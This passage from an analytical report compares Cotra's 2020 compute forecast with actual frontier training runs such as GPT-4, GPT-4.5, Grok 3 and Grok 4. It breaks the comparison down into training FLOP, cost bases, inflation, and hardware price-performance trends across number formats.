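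The largest run completed by the end of 2024 was either 5.0 × 10²⁵ or about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a difference of 0.85 orders of magnitude. Cotra's projection for that date, 1.6 × 10²⁶, lies between them, so a 2024 comparison can show a shortfall or an excess depending on whether xAI's run finished a few weeks earlier or later. The 2025 comparison doesn't have this problem, because Grok 4 came out almost six months before the end of the year.

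### Why GPT-5 was not the next record

OpenAI released GPT-5, its new flagship model, in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although the exact numbers are uncertain. OpenAI had previously raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation. Another such increase from GPT-4 would have required about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

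In pretraining, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training then improves its behaviour on particular kinds of task. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. New methods for reasoning models then made extra post-training far more effective. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they allowed a developer to cut pretraining compute tenfold and get the same performance. If the original model took 100 units of compute for pretraining and one for post-training, the new one would need 10 and one, or about a ninth of the total.

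OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, time and suitable training data. Larger models are also slower and more expensive to run during post-training. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, instead took a smaller model and scaled its post-training as far as it could. OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5, including experiments, than it did to develop GPT-4.5.

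The best models therefore often used much less compute than the largest runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI. Three times GPT-4's compute is 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about eight times that. Using the best model of 2025 to represent the largest run would make Cotra's projection look much too high.

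### Whether reinforcement learning counts

Much of the new post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Epoch AI's database includes the compute of any pretrained model that a developer builds on, but it records fine-tuning, a form of post-training, in a separate column. Denain and Wu's totals for final runs do not separate fine-tuning in this way.

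Compute used for reinforcement learning should count in a comparison with Cotra's projection. She forecast what a developer could afford, whatever the training method, and AlphaStar, which she used as the benchmark for spending in 2020, was trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

Until recently, it hardly mattered whether an estimate included post-training compute. If post-training uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, including it adds 0.004 OOM. At 10 percent it adds 0.04 OOM, and if the two stages are equal it adds 0.30. Epoch AI cited an estimate that reasoning post-training could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1 percent of pretraining compute to 100 percent in eight months. Epoch AI doubted that such growth could last much more than a year.

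The choice could determine whether Grok 3 or Grok 4 counts as the largest run for 2025. If xAI built Grok 4 on Grok 3's pretrained network, Grok 4's 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP would include the compute of that earlier run. Counting only pretraining would then leave Grok 3 as the largest, at no more than 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two figures are only 0.15 OOM apart, but the 2025 projection of 4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP falls between them.

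Reinforcement learning also makes the compute harder to count. The factor of six applies to tokens the network learns from. But the model must first generate each attempt, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, and the developer may discard many attempts. Multiplying chips by time covers all of this work, provided the utilization figure reflects how inefficient generation can be.

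The count excludes experiments because Cotra priced them separately. Synthetic data is a less clear case, because a developer may use a large model to write training text for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. This comparison leaves that compute out because including it would count the large model's run twice.

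### Unreleased runs

Public data leaves out the unreleased runs that the projection covers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes only publicly known models, though Epoch AI thinks these probably include the largest models at any time. Grok 3 was the first model in the dataset trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

The size of data centers gives an independent check. Epoch AI tracks the record for computing capacity at a single site, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match the site's total speed). The next table converts some of these values into the compute of a 100-day run that uses the whole site at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak. The results show what the sites could do under those assumptions, and nobody has observed runs of this size at them.

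| Site | Capacity from | H100-equivalents | Capacity over 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | 100,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | June 2025 | 300,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 760,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Colossus 2 | July 2026 (projected) | 1.1 million | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |

At the end of 2024, an unreleased run at a single tracked site could hardly have used much more compute than Grok 3. By the end of 2025, such a site could have supported a run with twice the compute of Grok 4, so public information could underestimate that year's largest run by 0.3 OOM.

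### A ceiling for 2026

Epoch AI has not published a higher training compute estimate for any 2026 model than for Grok 4. In September 2026 it still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and in early December Grok 4 was still the last and largest entry in its table of training costs, although developers had released several generations of models by then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November test of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on office tasks, but none of the nine most recent studies in its *AI scaling*, from April to November, estimates the training compute of a closed model.

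Data-center capacity can at least set an upper limit on a training run's compute. xAI's (now SpaceXAI's) Colossus 2 data center in Tennessee can supply about 946 MW to its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). By November, New Carlisle had overtaken it in power, with 1,037 MW, but Epoch AI still described Colossus 2 as the largest in computing capacity that month.

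Power can be converted into chips in two ways. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip, so 946 MW would run about 742,000 H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, which is why Epoch AI's projection for the site is higher, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. With the higher figure, a 100-day run gives

1.1 × 10⁶ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP

With 742,000 H100s, the estimate is 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run that started on 1 July, when the projected capacity was due, would have finished in early October, so it could count for 2026.

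A real run at Colossus 2 would probably be smaller. Epoch AI lists Cursor and Anthropic as users of the site alongside SpaceXAI. It also finds that data centers typically use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. The power figure is an estimate, which Epoch AI expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

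The ceiling would rise to 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 50 percent utilization, and using 8-bit numbers could raise it by up to another factor of two. A developer can also spread a run over several sites. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5, according to remarks by its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model. Epoch AI converts the power capacity OpenAI has disclosed for all its data centers into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI had used all of them for one 100-day run, under the same assumptions, it would have reached 5.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP but had no computing capacity left to serve its users.

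If the estimate for Grok 4 is right, the largest run completed by the end of 2026 is therefore at least 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the 40 percent assumption, it could be as large as 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP at a single site. These bounds are 0.88 orders of magnitude apart, and Cotra's projection of 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP lies between them.

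## Putting a dollar figure on the same run

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 run cost about $40 million, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run, or about $800 million, counting the price of the whole cluster. Renting the same chips by the hour would probably have cost around $80 million. Using the highest figure instead of the lowest reduces FLOP per dollar by 1.30 OOM. Every gap between projected and actual compute up to 2025 is less than half that size, so the choice of cost basis can decide whether a gap is attributed to spending or to price-performance.

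### What the hardware loses during a run

A developer that owns its cluster still has it when the run ends, but the cluster is worth less because newer chips do the same work for less money. Cottier and colleagues charge that loss to the run. They assume that hardware loses 0.14 OOM of its value a year, based on how fast chip price-performance has improved, so a chip keeps about 72 percent of its value after one year. Their formula has two steps:

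start value per chip = purchase price per chip / 10^(0.14 × age in years)

hardware cost = start value per chip × (chip-hours / 8760) × 0.322

The purchase price includes the chip's share of the server and the network. The number 8760 is the hours in a year, and 0.322 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10, which converts the yearly loss into a simple rate. This approximation gives a loss of 32 percent over a full year instead of the exact 28 percent, but the difference is negligible for a run of a few months.

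The training run for BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, is a good example because its developers published a total cost and the number of Nvidia A100 chip-hours it used.

1. An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server multiplies that by 1.66 and the network by 1.23, which gives about $30,600 per chip.
2. The age of the hardware counts from 90 days after the chip's release, or August 2020. With a training start in March 2022, the hardware is about 1.6 years old and worth $18,300 per chip.
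3. BLOOM took 1,161,261 chip-hours, or 132.6 chip-years. Multiplying by 0.322 and by $18,300 gives $782,000.
4. For electricity, assume that each chip and its share of the server draw at most 0.8 kW. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the average draw is 75 percent of the maximum, and they add 25 percent for cooling and power distribution. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about $70,000.

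The total is about $850,000. The paper's own figure is $0.8 million in one place and $0.9 million in another.

BLOOM's developers reported spending $3 million, including experiments. The final run used 37 percent of the project's energy, from which Cottier and colleagues infer a real cost of about $1.2 million. That is closer to the amortized estimate than to their rental estimate of $2 million. The only other model they could check was Meta's OPT-175B. Its cost, inferred from the training log, was $1.98 million, which is closer to the rental estimate of $1.5 million than to the amortized estimate of $0.7 million. Two models are too few to show which method comes closer to what developers pay, and neither was among the most expensive of its time.

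The same formula explains why GPT-4's two figures are so far apart. According to Cottier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the run should be compared with Cotra's projection for 2022. If the run took three months on A100s, the hardware had lost 43 percent of its value before training began and lost 8 percent of the remainder during the run. The loss during the run comes to 4.6 percent of the $800 million purchase price, or $37 million, and electricity brings the total close to $40 million.

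Other ways of amortizing the same cluster give quite different answers. Epoch AI's 2023 study of training costs spread the purchase price evenly over two years. A three-month run would then use up an eighth of the price, or $100 million for GPT-4's cluster, which is 0.43 OOM more than the $37 million. The exact rate of yearly loss matters less within the newer method. Cottier and colleagues found that costs fell by 15 percent on average when they lowered the rate to 0.10 OOM and rose by 10 percent when they raised it to 0.18.

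The study was the most detailed of its kind in 2024, and most later cost figures build on it. Its price database has 142 entries for 24 kinds of hardware. It covers models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that ranked in the top ten for training compute when they came out. The first version included 45 such models, according to Epoch AI's summary. The current version uses 41 and estimates that the amortized cost of frontier runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million, were the most expensive runs that developers had announced.

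Rental costs and purchase costs each grew about 2.5-fold a year, so the choice between them hardly affects the growth rate. It does affect the dollar level, which matters for a comparison with Cotra's figure for a particular year. Individual estimates are also rough. For a model trained on Nvidia chips, Cottier and colleagues are 90 percent confident that the true amortized cost is between 0.3 and 4 times their estimate. The range is wide mostly because the number of chip-hours is uncertain.

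### Renting the chips or buying the cluster

The rental calculation uses only the number of chip-hours and the hourly price of a chip. The $80 million for GPT-4 is simply double the amortized figure, in line with the average difference between the two methods. For their rental estimates, Cottier and colleagues mostly used the discounted price for a three-year commitment, because the quotes they requested from providers showed that buyers can negotiate prices well below the public rate.

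Rental prices also depend on the date. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* reports that spot prices, the prices for immediate use, were more than 40 percent above a recent low. A developer paying 40 percent more for the same chips would get 0.15 OOM fewer FLOP per dollar.

The rental basis reflects what some developers actually paid. Epoch AI says that OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI hardware in 2024 and relied on cloud companies. But xAI trained Grok 4 in its own data center, so for that run a rental price stands in for the cost of ownership.

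The third basis includes the full price of the cluster in the cost of the run. *Report on frontier model training* defines a model's cost as the price of all the hardware necessary for the run, plus energy, salaries, maintenance and other operating costs while the developer creates the model. This is a sensible way to estimate how much money a company must raise before it can train a frontier model. But it overstates spending on one run, because the company can use the same cluster for the next run or rent it out.

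The choice of cost basis also changes how the length of a run affects the split. Suppose OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on the same cluster for six months instead of three, doubling both compute and chip-hours. On the rental basis, the bill also doubles and FLOP per dollar stays the same, so all 0.30 OOM of extra compute counts as spending. The amortized basis gives nearly the same result, although the later months cost slightly less as the chips age. On the purchase basis, the bill stays near $800 million, apart from three more months of operating costs, so almost all of the 0.30 OOM counts as higher FLOP per dollar, even though the chips are no better or cheaper.

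The size of the cluster has the opposite effect. Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours could come from 100,000 chips running for 102 days or 200,000 running for 51. Both clusters cost the same to rent for the run, but the larger one costs twice as much to buy.

### Why Google's runs look cheap

Google trains its models on its own chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which it doesn't sell, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimated one by taking the geometric mean of two figures: what a TPU might cost to manufacture, based on estimates of Nvidia's production costs, and what a buyer would pay for an Nvidia chip of equivalent performance. For the TPU v4, these were $2,203 and $12,119, which gave an estimated price of $5,176.

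The manufacturing estimate understates what a TPU costs Google because it leaves out design costs, and the equivalent Nvidia price overstates it because it includes Nvidia's profit. The mean of the two is a reasonable guess. But a company that buys Nvidia chips pays that profit, so similar hardware is priced lower in a TPU run than in an Nvidia run. At the equivalent Nvidia price, a TPU v4 would cost 2.3 times as much, a difference of 0.37 OOM.

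This probably accounts for much of the difference between the two record runs of 2023. In Epoch AI's table of training costs, training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $40 million, while training Gemini Ultra took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $30 million. Google therefore seems to have got 3.2 times as many operations per dollar, or 0.50 OOM more. Gemini Ultra's cost rises to about $70 million if the TPUs are valued at the equivalent Nvidia price, and falls to about $13 million at the manufacturing estimate.

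TPUs also affect the growth rate. Without them, amortized costs grew about threefold a year instead of 2.4-fold.

### GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4

OpenAI has not published the cost of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates it on the rental basis from the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the hourly price, because the evidence about the cluster and the duration is better than the evidence about the model's FLOP count. Each input has a range with a 10 percent chance that the true value is lower and a 10 percent chance that it is higher:

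| Input | Low | High | Midpoint (geometric) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

Multiplying the midpoints gives about 185 million H100-hours and a cost of $390 million. If the three errors are independent, the 80 percent interval for the cost is about $205 million to $750 million. The calculation doesn't use the FLOP count, so dividing GPT-4.5's estimated compute by this cost gives FLOP per dollar without assuming it in advance.

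Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, five months before OpenAI released the model. If those dates are right, GPT-4.5, at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, replaces Gemini Ultra, at 5.0 × 10²⁵, as the lower candidate for the largest run completed by the end of 2024. Both candidates, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, would then exceed the projected 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though GPT-4.5 would do so by only 0.12 OOM.

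The cost estimate is also lower than at least one developer expected. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said companies would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. Cottier and colleagues take him to mean the amortized cost. GPT-4.5 probably cost less than half that amount, so either he was referring to a different run or measuring cost differently, or spending grew more slowly than he expected.

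Epoch AI estimated the cost of training Grok 4 in two ways. It first multiplied the 246 million H100-hours by a rental price between $1.90 and $2.20 per hour, which gave a median of $490 million. It then estimated how much value the hardware lost during the run and added the price of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which also came to $490 million.

The agreement is a little surprising because rental estimates were twice the amortized ones for earlier models. The estimates probably agree partly because the rental price of about $2 an hour is a competitive market price, whereas Cottier and colleagues used the largest cloud providers' prices for most models. The agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would provide, since both calculations start from the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI scaled up from Grok 3. If Epoch AI scaled the chip-hours and the FLOP count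 by the same factor, an error in that factor would change spending and compute by the same proportion and wouldn't affect FLOP per dollar.

Epoch AI's cost table has no row for Grok 3. Grok 3 used about 70 percent of Grok 4's compute, so at the same FLOP per dollar it would have cost about $340 million. This estimate is useful for judging the level of spending, but not for splitting Grok 3's gap into spending and price-performance, because it assumes Grok 4's price-performance.

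### What the bill leaves out

All of these figures cover only the final run. Developers first train smaller models, test ideas and sometimes abandon failed runs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that this work raises a model's total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. The evidence is thin but consistent. OPT-175B's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run, and the smaller versions of BLOOM used about 63 percent of the project's compute. For GPT-4, amortized hardware costs $90 million over the whole development, compared with $40 million for the final run, including electricity.

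The other large cost left out is staff. For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, researchers and engineers account for 29 to 49 percent of the total development cost if their pay includes company shares. The share is highest for Gemini Ultra, partly because it has 941 listed contributors and partly because the calculation assigns its TPUs such a low cost. The amortized figures also leave out data center buildings, interest on loans and the cost of acquiring training data.

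Leaving out staff and experiments is correct here because Cotra's $1 billion covered only the final run's compute. These omissions explain why published budgets are so much larger. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that sum covers serving customers and research as well as any final run.

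### Converting to 2020 dollars

Cotra projected spending in 2020 dollars, and Epoch AI's cost table is in 2023 dollars. The US consumer price index averaged 258.8 in 2020 and 304.7 in 2023, so dividing Epoch's costs by 1.18 converts them to 2020 dollars. This lowers spending by 0.07 OOM and raises FLOP per dollar by the same amount.

| Run | Estimated cost | Basis | In 2020 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
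| GPT-4 | $40 million | Amortized | $34 million |
| Gemini Ultra | $30 million | Amortized, with estimated TPU prices | $25 million |
| GPT-4.5 | $390 million | Rental | $330 million |
| Grok 3 | $340 million | Scaled down from Grok 4 | $290 million |
| Grok 4 | $490 million | Rental and amortized | $420 million |

The table applies the 2023 index to every run. The costs of GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are partly in 2024 and 2025 prices, when the index was a few percent higher, but correcting for this would lower their spending by less than 0.03 OOM. Adjusting for inflation matters much less than the choice of basis, although it always works in the same direction.

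### The basis that fits the projection

Cotra's estimate of FLOP per dollar started from the price of renting a V100 for an hour. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes cloud rental prices as a useful proxy for the price of compute because they include all the provider's costs and a profit margin. Her projected compute is spending multiplied by the FLOP that a dollar of rental buys, so the dollar figure for the actual run should also use rental prices.

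Cotra's $1 billion was an estimate of what the run itself would cost. She based it on a judgment about what companies could afford, not on a calculation of chip-hours, so one could object that it should cover the cluster a company must buy. But she took AlphaStar's $1 million as the recent record, and that figure makes sense only if DeepMind's hardware was available for other work afterwards.

AlphaStar also shows how badly a mismatch can distort the comparison. Epoch AI puts its amortized cost at $100,000, a tenth of the cost Cotra used for nearly the same compute, partly because the amortized method gives TPUs a low price. Comparing the two figures would put spending about 1 OOM below Cotra's and FLOP per dollar about 1 OOM above, even though DeepMind had completed the run before she made her forecast. The mismatch is smaller for GPT-3, which has an amortized cost of $2 million against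 the $4.6 million that one forecaster in the 2022 tournament cited.

The next table compares GPT-4 with the projection for the end of 2022, which was $150 million in spending and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. All amounts are in 2020 dollars, and the rental row assumes the average factor of two.

| Basis | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Spending gap | FLOP-per-dollar gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized | $34 million | 6.2 × 10¹⁷ | −0.64 OOM | +0.55 OOM |
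| Rental | $68 million | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | −0.34 OOM | +0.25 OOM |
| Purchase | $680 million | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | +0.66 OOM | −0.75 OOM |

The two gaps add up to −0.09 OOM in every row because GPT-4 used slightly less compute than projected. At rental prices, OpenAI spent less than half of what Cotra projected and got more compute per dollar than she expected. At the cluster's purchase price, it spent far more than projected and got much less compute per dollar. Spending exceeded the 2020 forecast only on this second basis, which is the one people use when they support that claim with the price of a cluster.

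Gemini Ultra's cost estimate needs more adjustment than GPT-4's to put it on a rental basis. Valuing its TPUs like Nvidia chips raises the cost to $70 million, or about $60 million in 2020 dollars, before adding a cloud provider's margin. Even twice that would be well below the $283 million projected for the end of 2023.

Rental and amortized cost both come to $490 million for Grok 4, so the choice between them doesn't affect the comparison for 2025, the year for which Cotra gave her figures directly. In 2020 dollars, xAI spent about $420 million on the run, 0.38 OOM less than the projected $1 billion.

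Epoch AI doesn't estimate what Grok 4's cluster cost to buy, but its amortized figure allows a rough calculation. Electricity accounts for about $40 million of that figure, which leaves $450 million of lost hardware value, or $1.83 per H100-hour. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues assume, each chip, with its server and network, would have been worth about $50,000 at the start of the run. A cluster of 100,000 would therefore have cost at least $5 billion, or $4.2 billion in 2020 dollars. Using that cost would change the spending gap from −0.38 to about +0.63 OOM.

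## Separating cheaper chips from lower precision

Dividing Grok 4's 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP by its cost of $420 million in 2020 dollars gives 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, three times what Cotra projected for 2025. Cheaper chips or training with lower-precision numbers on the same chips could produce an increase like this. The difference matters for forecasts because a developer can switch from 16 bits to 8 only once, while chip makers may keep lowering the price of a 16-bit operation for years.

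### Why fewer bits mean more operations

A computer stores each number as a row of bits, and the number format determines what those bits mean. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, several give the exponent, which sets the rough size of the number, and the rest give its digits. A 32-bit floating-point number is accurate to about seven decimal digits. The 4-bit format on Nvidia's newest chips has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the digits, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

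A circuit that multiplies short numbers takes up less of the chip, so more of them fit. Long multiplication by hand shows why: two eight-digit numbers require 64 single-digit products, and two four-digit numbers require only 16. Short numbers also take up less memory, and the chip spends less time moving them around. As a rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's peak speed, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

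Lower precision arrived together with matrix units, specialised circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once instead of one pair at a time. Nvidia's main data-center chips have had these units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, since the V100 in 2017. On the V100, going from 32 to 16 bits doubles the speed, from 1.6 × 10¹³ to 3.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and moving the work to the matrix units then quadruples it. On the H100, the shorter format gives a factor of two and the matrix units a further factor of seven. Most of the increase therefore comes from the matrix units, although people often credit all of it to lower precision.

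### Speeds and prices from the V100 to Blackwell

| Chip | 32-bit, ordinary units | 16-bit, matrix units | 8-bit | 4-bit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | – | – | About $1 an hour to rent |
| A100 (2020) | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ (integers) | – | $12,000 to $15,000 |
| H100 (2022) | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | – | $30,000 in 2023, $26,000 in 2025 |
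| GB200 (2024) | 9.0 × 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | About $37,000 |
| GB300 (2025) | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | About $42,000 |

All speeds in the table are peak FLOP/s for a single chip. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for data in which at least two of every four numbers are zero. Ordinary training doesn't produce that pattern, so the table omits those speeds.

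The 32-bit and 16-bit speeds come from Epoch AI's hardware data, apart from the V100's more exact 16-bit figure. The GB200 and GB300 are Nvidia Blackwell chips that share a board with a CPU. Their 8-bit and 4-bit speeds are their 16-bit speeds times the multiples Nvidia gives. The B200 and B300, versions of the same chips for other servers, are about 10 percent slower.

The H100 prices are Epoch AI's estimates of what buyers paid. The Blackwell prices and the lower A100 price are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip's performance per dollar relative to an H100. For example, a GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and delivers 1.76 times the performance per dollar, so it must cost about 1.4 times as much. Epoch AI's definition of performance affects the GB300's calculated price and one of the trends below.

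At 16 bits, an H100 bought in 2025 offered about 1.5 times as much speed per dollar as an A100, adjusted for inflation. In 2023, when the H100 cost more, it offered only about 1.3 times as much. The GB300 offers slightly less 16-bit speed per dollar than the GB200 because buyers pay extra for its 4-bit speed, which doesn't make 16-bit training faster.

The 32-bit column would show much less improvement in the same chips. From the V100 to the H100, 32-bit speed rose 4.2-fold while 16-bit speed on matrix units rose 7.9-fold, and the gap widened with Blackwell. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) charts the 32-bit peak, with the caveat that modern training usually runs faster at lower precision. The 32-bit peak provides a consistent long-run series, but it leaves out most of what AI developers have gained since 2017.

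### Why the measured trends disagree

In Cotra's projection, FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or grows 32 percent a year. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, working with Epoch AI, did the first large study to test that rate in 2022. They fitted a trend to 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent interval from 2.24 to 2.72. For 26 chips that machine-learning researchers commonly used, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the interval was wider, from 1.54 to 3.13 years. They also suspected that part of the faster rate came from laboratories choosing better chips rather than from better hardware.

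Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT collected data on 102 Nvidia data-center chips released from 2007 to 2025. They found that speed per dollar grew by 41 percent a year at 16 bits and 31 percent at 32 bits. They also list Epoch AI's rate for machine-learning hardware, which is 30 percent a year in both formats.

Epoch AI's newest series uses bit-operations, which are a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bits in each number it processes. One 16-bit operation therefore counts as much as two 8-bit operations. Epoch AI divides the bit-operations of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them. The result grew by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent.

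| Trend | Growth per year | Speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's projection | 32% | Achieved in training | Rental |
| Epoch AI, 2022, all graphics chips | 33% | 32-bit peak | Release price |
| Epoch AI, 2022, machine-learning chips | 40% | 32-bit peak | Release price |
| Epoch AI, hardware page | 30% | Peak at a fixed format | Whole server, per chip |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 41% | Best available 16-bit peak | Release price |
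| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 31% | Best available 32-bit peak | Release price |
| Epoch AI, bit-operations | 49% | Peak times bits | Price paid, weighted by spending |

The treatment of number formats makes the biggest difference. Bergal (2019), an older study that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite, estimated that price-performance doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, every 3.0 years for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, and every 1.8 years for a faster 16-bit operation that multiplies and adds in one step. These doubling times correspond to growth rates of 17 to 47 percent a year.

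Even a series labelled 16-bit throughout can include a change of hardware. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speeds for the earlier ones. Their 16-bit trend includes the arrival of 16-bit circuits in 2016 and matrix units in 2017, which together raised speeds about tenfold. Spread evenly over 18 years, a tenfold step adds 14 percent a year, and removing it would lower the growth rate from 41 percent to roughly 24 percent. This correction is rough because a fitted trend doesn't spread a step evenly, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that raw operations per second grew by about 20 percent a year, with matrix units and shorter number formats adding further gains.

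Del Sozzo and colleagues have a good reason for combining matrix units and ordinary cores. The two share the chip's limited space, so counting only one misrepresents what buyers get. But both changes happened before 2020, so a trend that includes them is too fast to use as a measure of what happened after Cotra's forecast.

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, is an extreme case of comparing chips across number formats. According to one version, AI speed increased a thousandfold between 2016 and 2024. That figure compares the P100 at 16 bits, with 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, to a Blackwell chip at 4 bits, with 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on data with enough zeros. With both chips at 16 bits and no speedup from zeros, the increase is about 130-fold. The 4-bit format adds another factor of four, and the zeros add a factor of two. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that such a trend can't continue, since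 the number of bits can't keep halving.

Measuring performance in bit-operations should remove this problem, because a chip that doubles its speed by halving its bits gains nothing by that measure. The GB300 is an exception because its 4-bit speed is six times its 16-bit speed, rather than four times, so it gets 50 percent more bit-operations at 4 bits than at 16. Epoch AI says the chip has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, which is about right using its 4-bit speed. Using its 16-bit speed would give about 130 times.

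The GB300 has a noticeable effect on the trend because it accounted for more than half of spending by the end of 2025. Fitting a trend to Epoch AI's quarterly figures gives the same growth rate Epoch reports, 49 percent a year. Rating the GB300 at its 16-bit speed instead reduces that rate to about 40 percent.

Weighting by spending also makes growth uneven over time. The series grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Epoch AI expresses Grok 4's computing time in H100-hours, and the H100's performance per dollar rose by only about 25 percent between early 2023 and late 2025. The later surge therefore has little bearing on the largest run of 2025, but it may matter a lot for runs in 2026.

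Prices are less certain than speeds. Nvidia usually doesn't announce an official price for its best data-center chips, and large customers negotiate their own deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave roughly a third of their chips out of the per-dollar analysis. Epoch AI's bit-operations series uses reported transactions and executives' statements, but for Google's and Amazon's chips it uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. In that series, Google's TPU v6e appears to deliver nearly six times the performance per dollar of an H100, partly because its price includes no profit for Google.

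The studies also differ in what a price covers. The bit-operations series counts only the chip or its module. On its hardware page, Epoch AI divides the price of an eight-chip server by eight. The rental prices behind Cotra's projection must also cover the server, the network and electricity, so a trend based on chip prices alone will be too fast if those other costs fall more slowly. Inflation matters less, since the bit-operations trend is 49 percent a year with an adjustment for it and 45 percent without.

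Growth of 30 to 41 percent a year multiplies speed per dollar by 3.7 to 5.6 over five years, compared with 4 in the projection. This range runs from 0.03 OOM below the projection to 0.14 OOM above it, so the fixed-format trends don't suggest a large error in Cotra's growth rate.

### From the V100 to the H100

The two effects can also be separated by directly comparing the chip behind Cotra's 2020 value with the chip whose hours Epoch AI uses to measure Grok 4's training time. Rental prices are the right basis because Cotra used them too. Grok 4's rental price works out to about $2 per chip-hour, or $1.69 in 2020 dollars.

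| Step | Factor | OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 16 bits | × 7.9 | +0.90 |
| Rental price, from $1.00 to $1.69 an hour | ÷ 1.7 | −0.23 |
| **Price-performance at fixed 16 bits** | **× 4.7** | **+0.67** |
| Switching the H100 from 16 to 8 bits | × 2.0 | +0.30 |
| **Price-performance with 8-bit training** | **× 9.4** | **+0.97** |

Cotra projects a fourfold rise in price-performance between 2020 and 2025, or 0.60 OOM. At a fixed 16 bits, hardware improved by only 0.07 OOM more than that. But if the V100 is priced at $1.50 an hour, which reproduces her spreadsheet's starting value exactly, the improvement rises to 0.85 OOM, which is 0.24 OOM more than projected.

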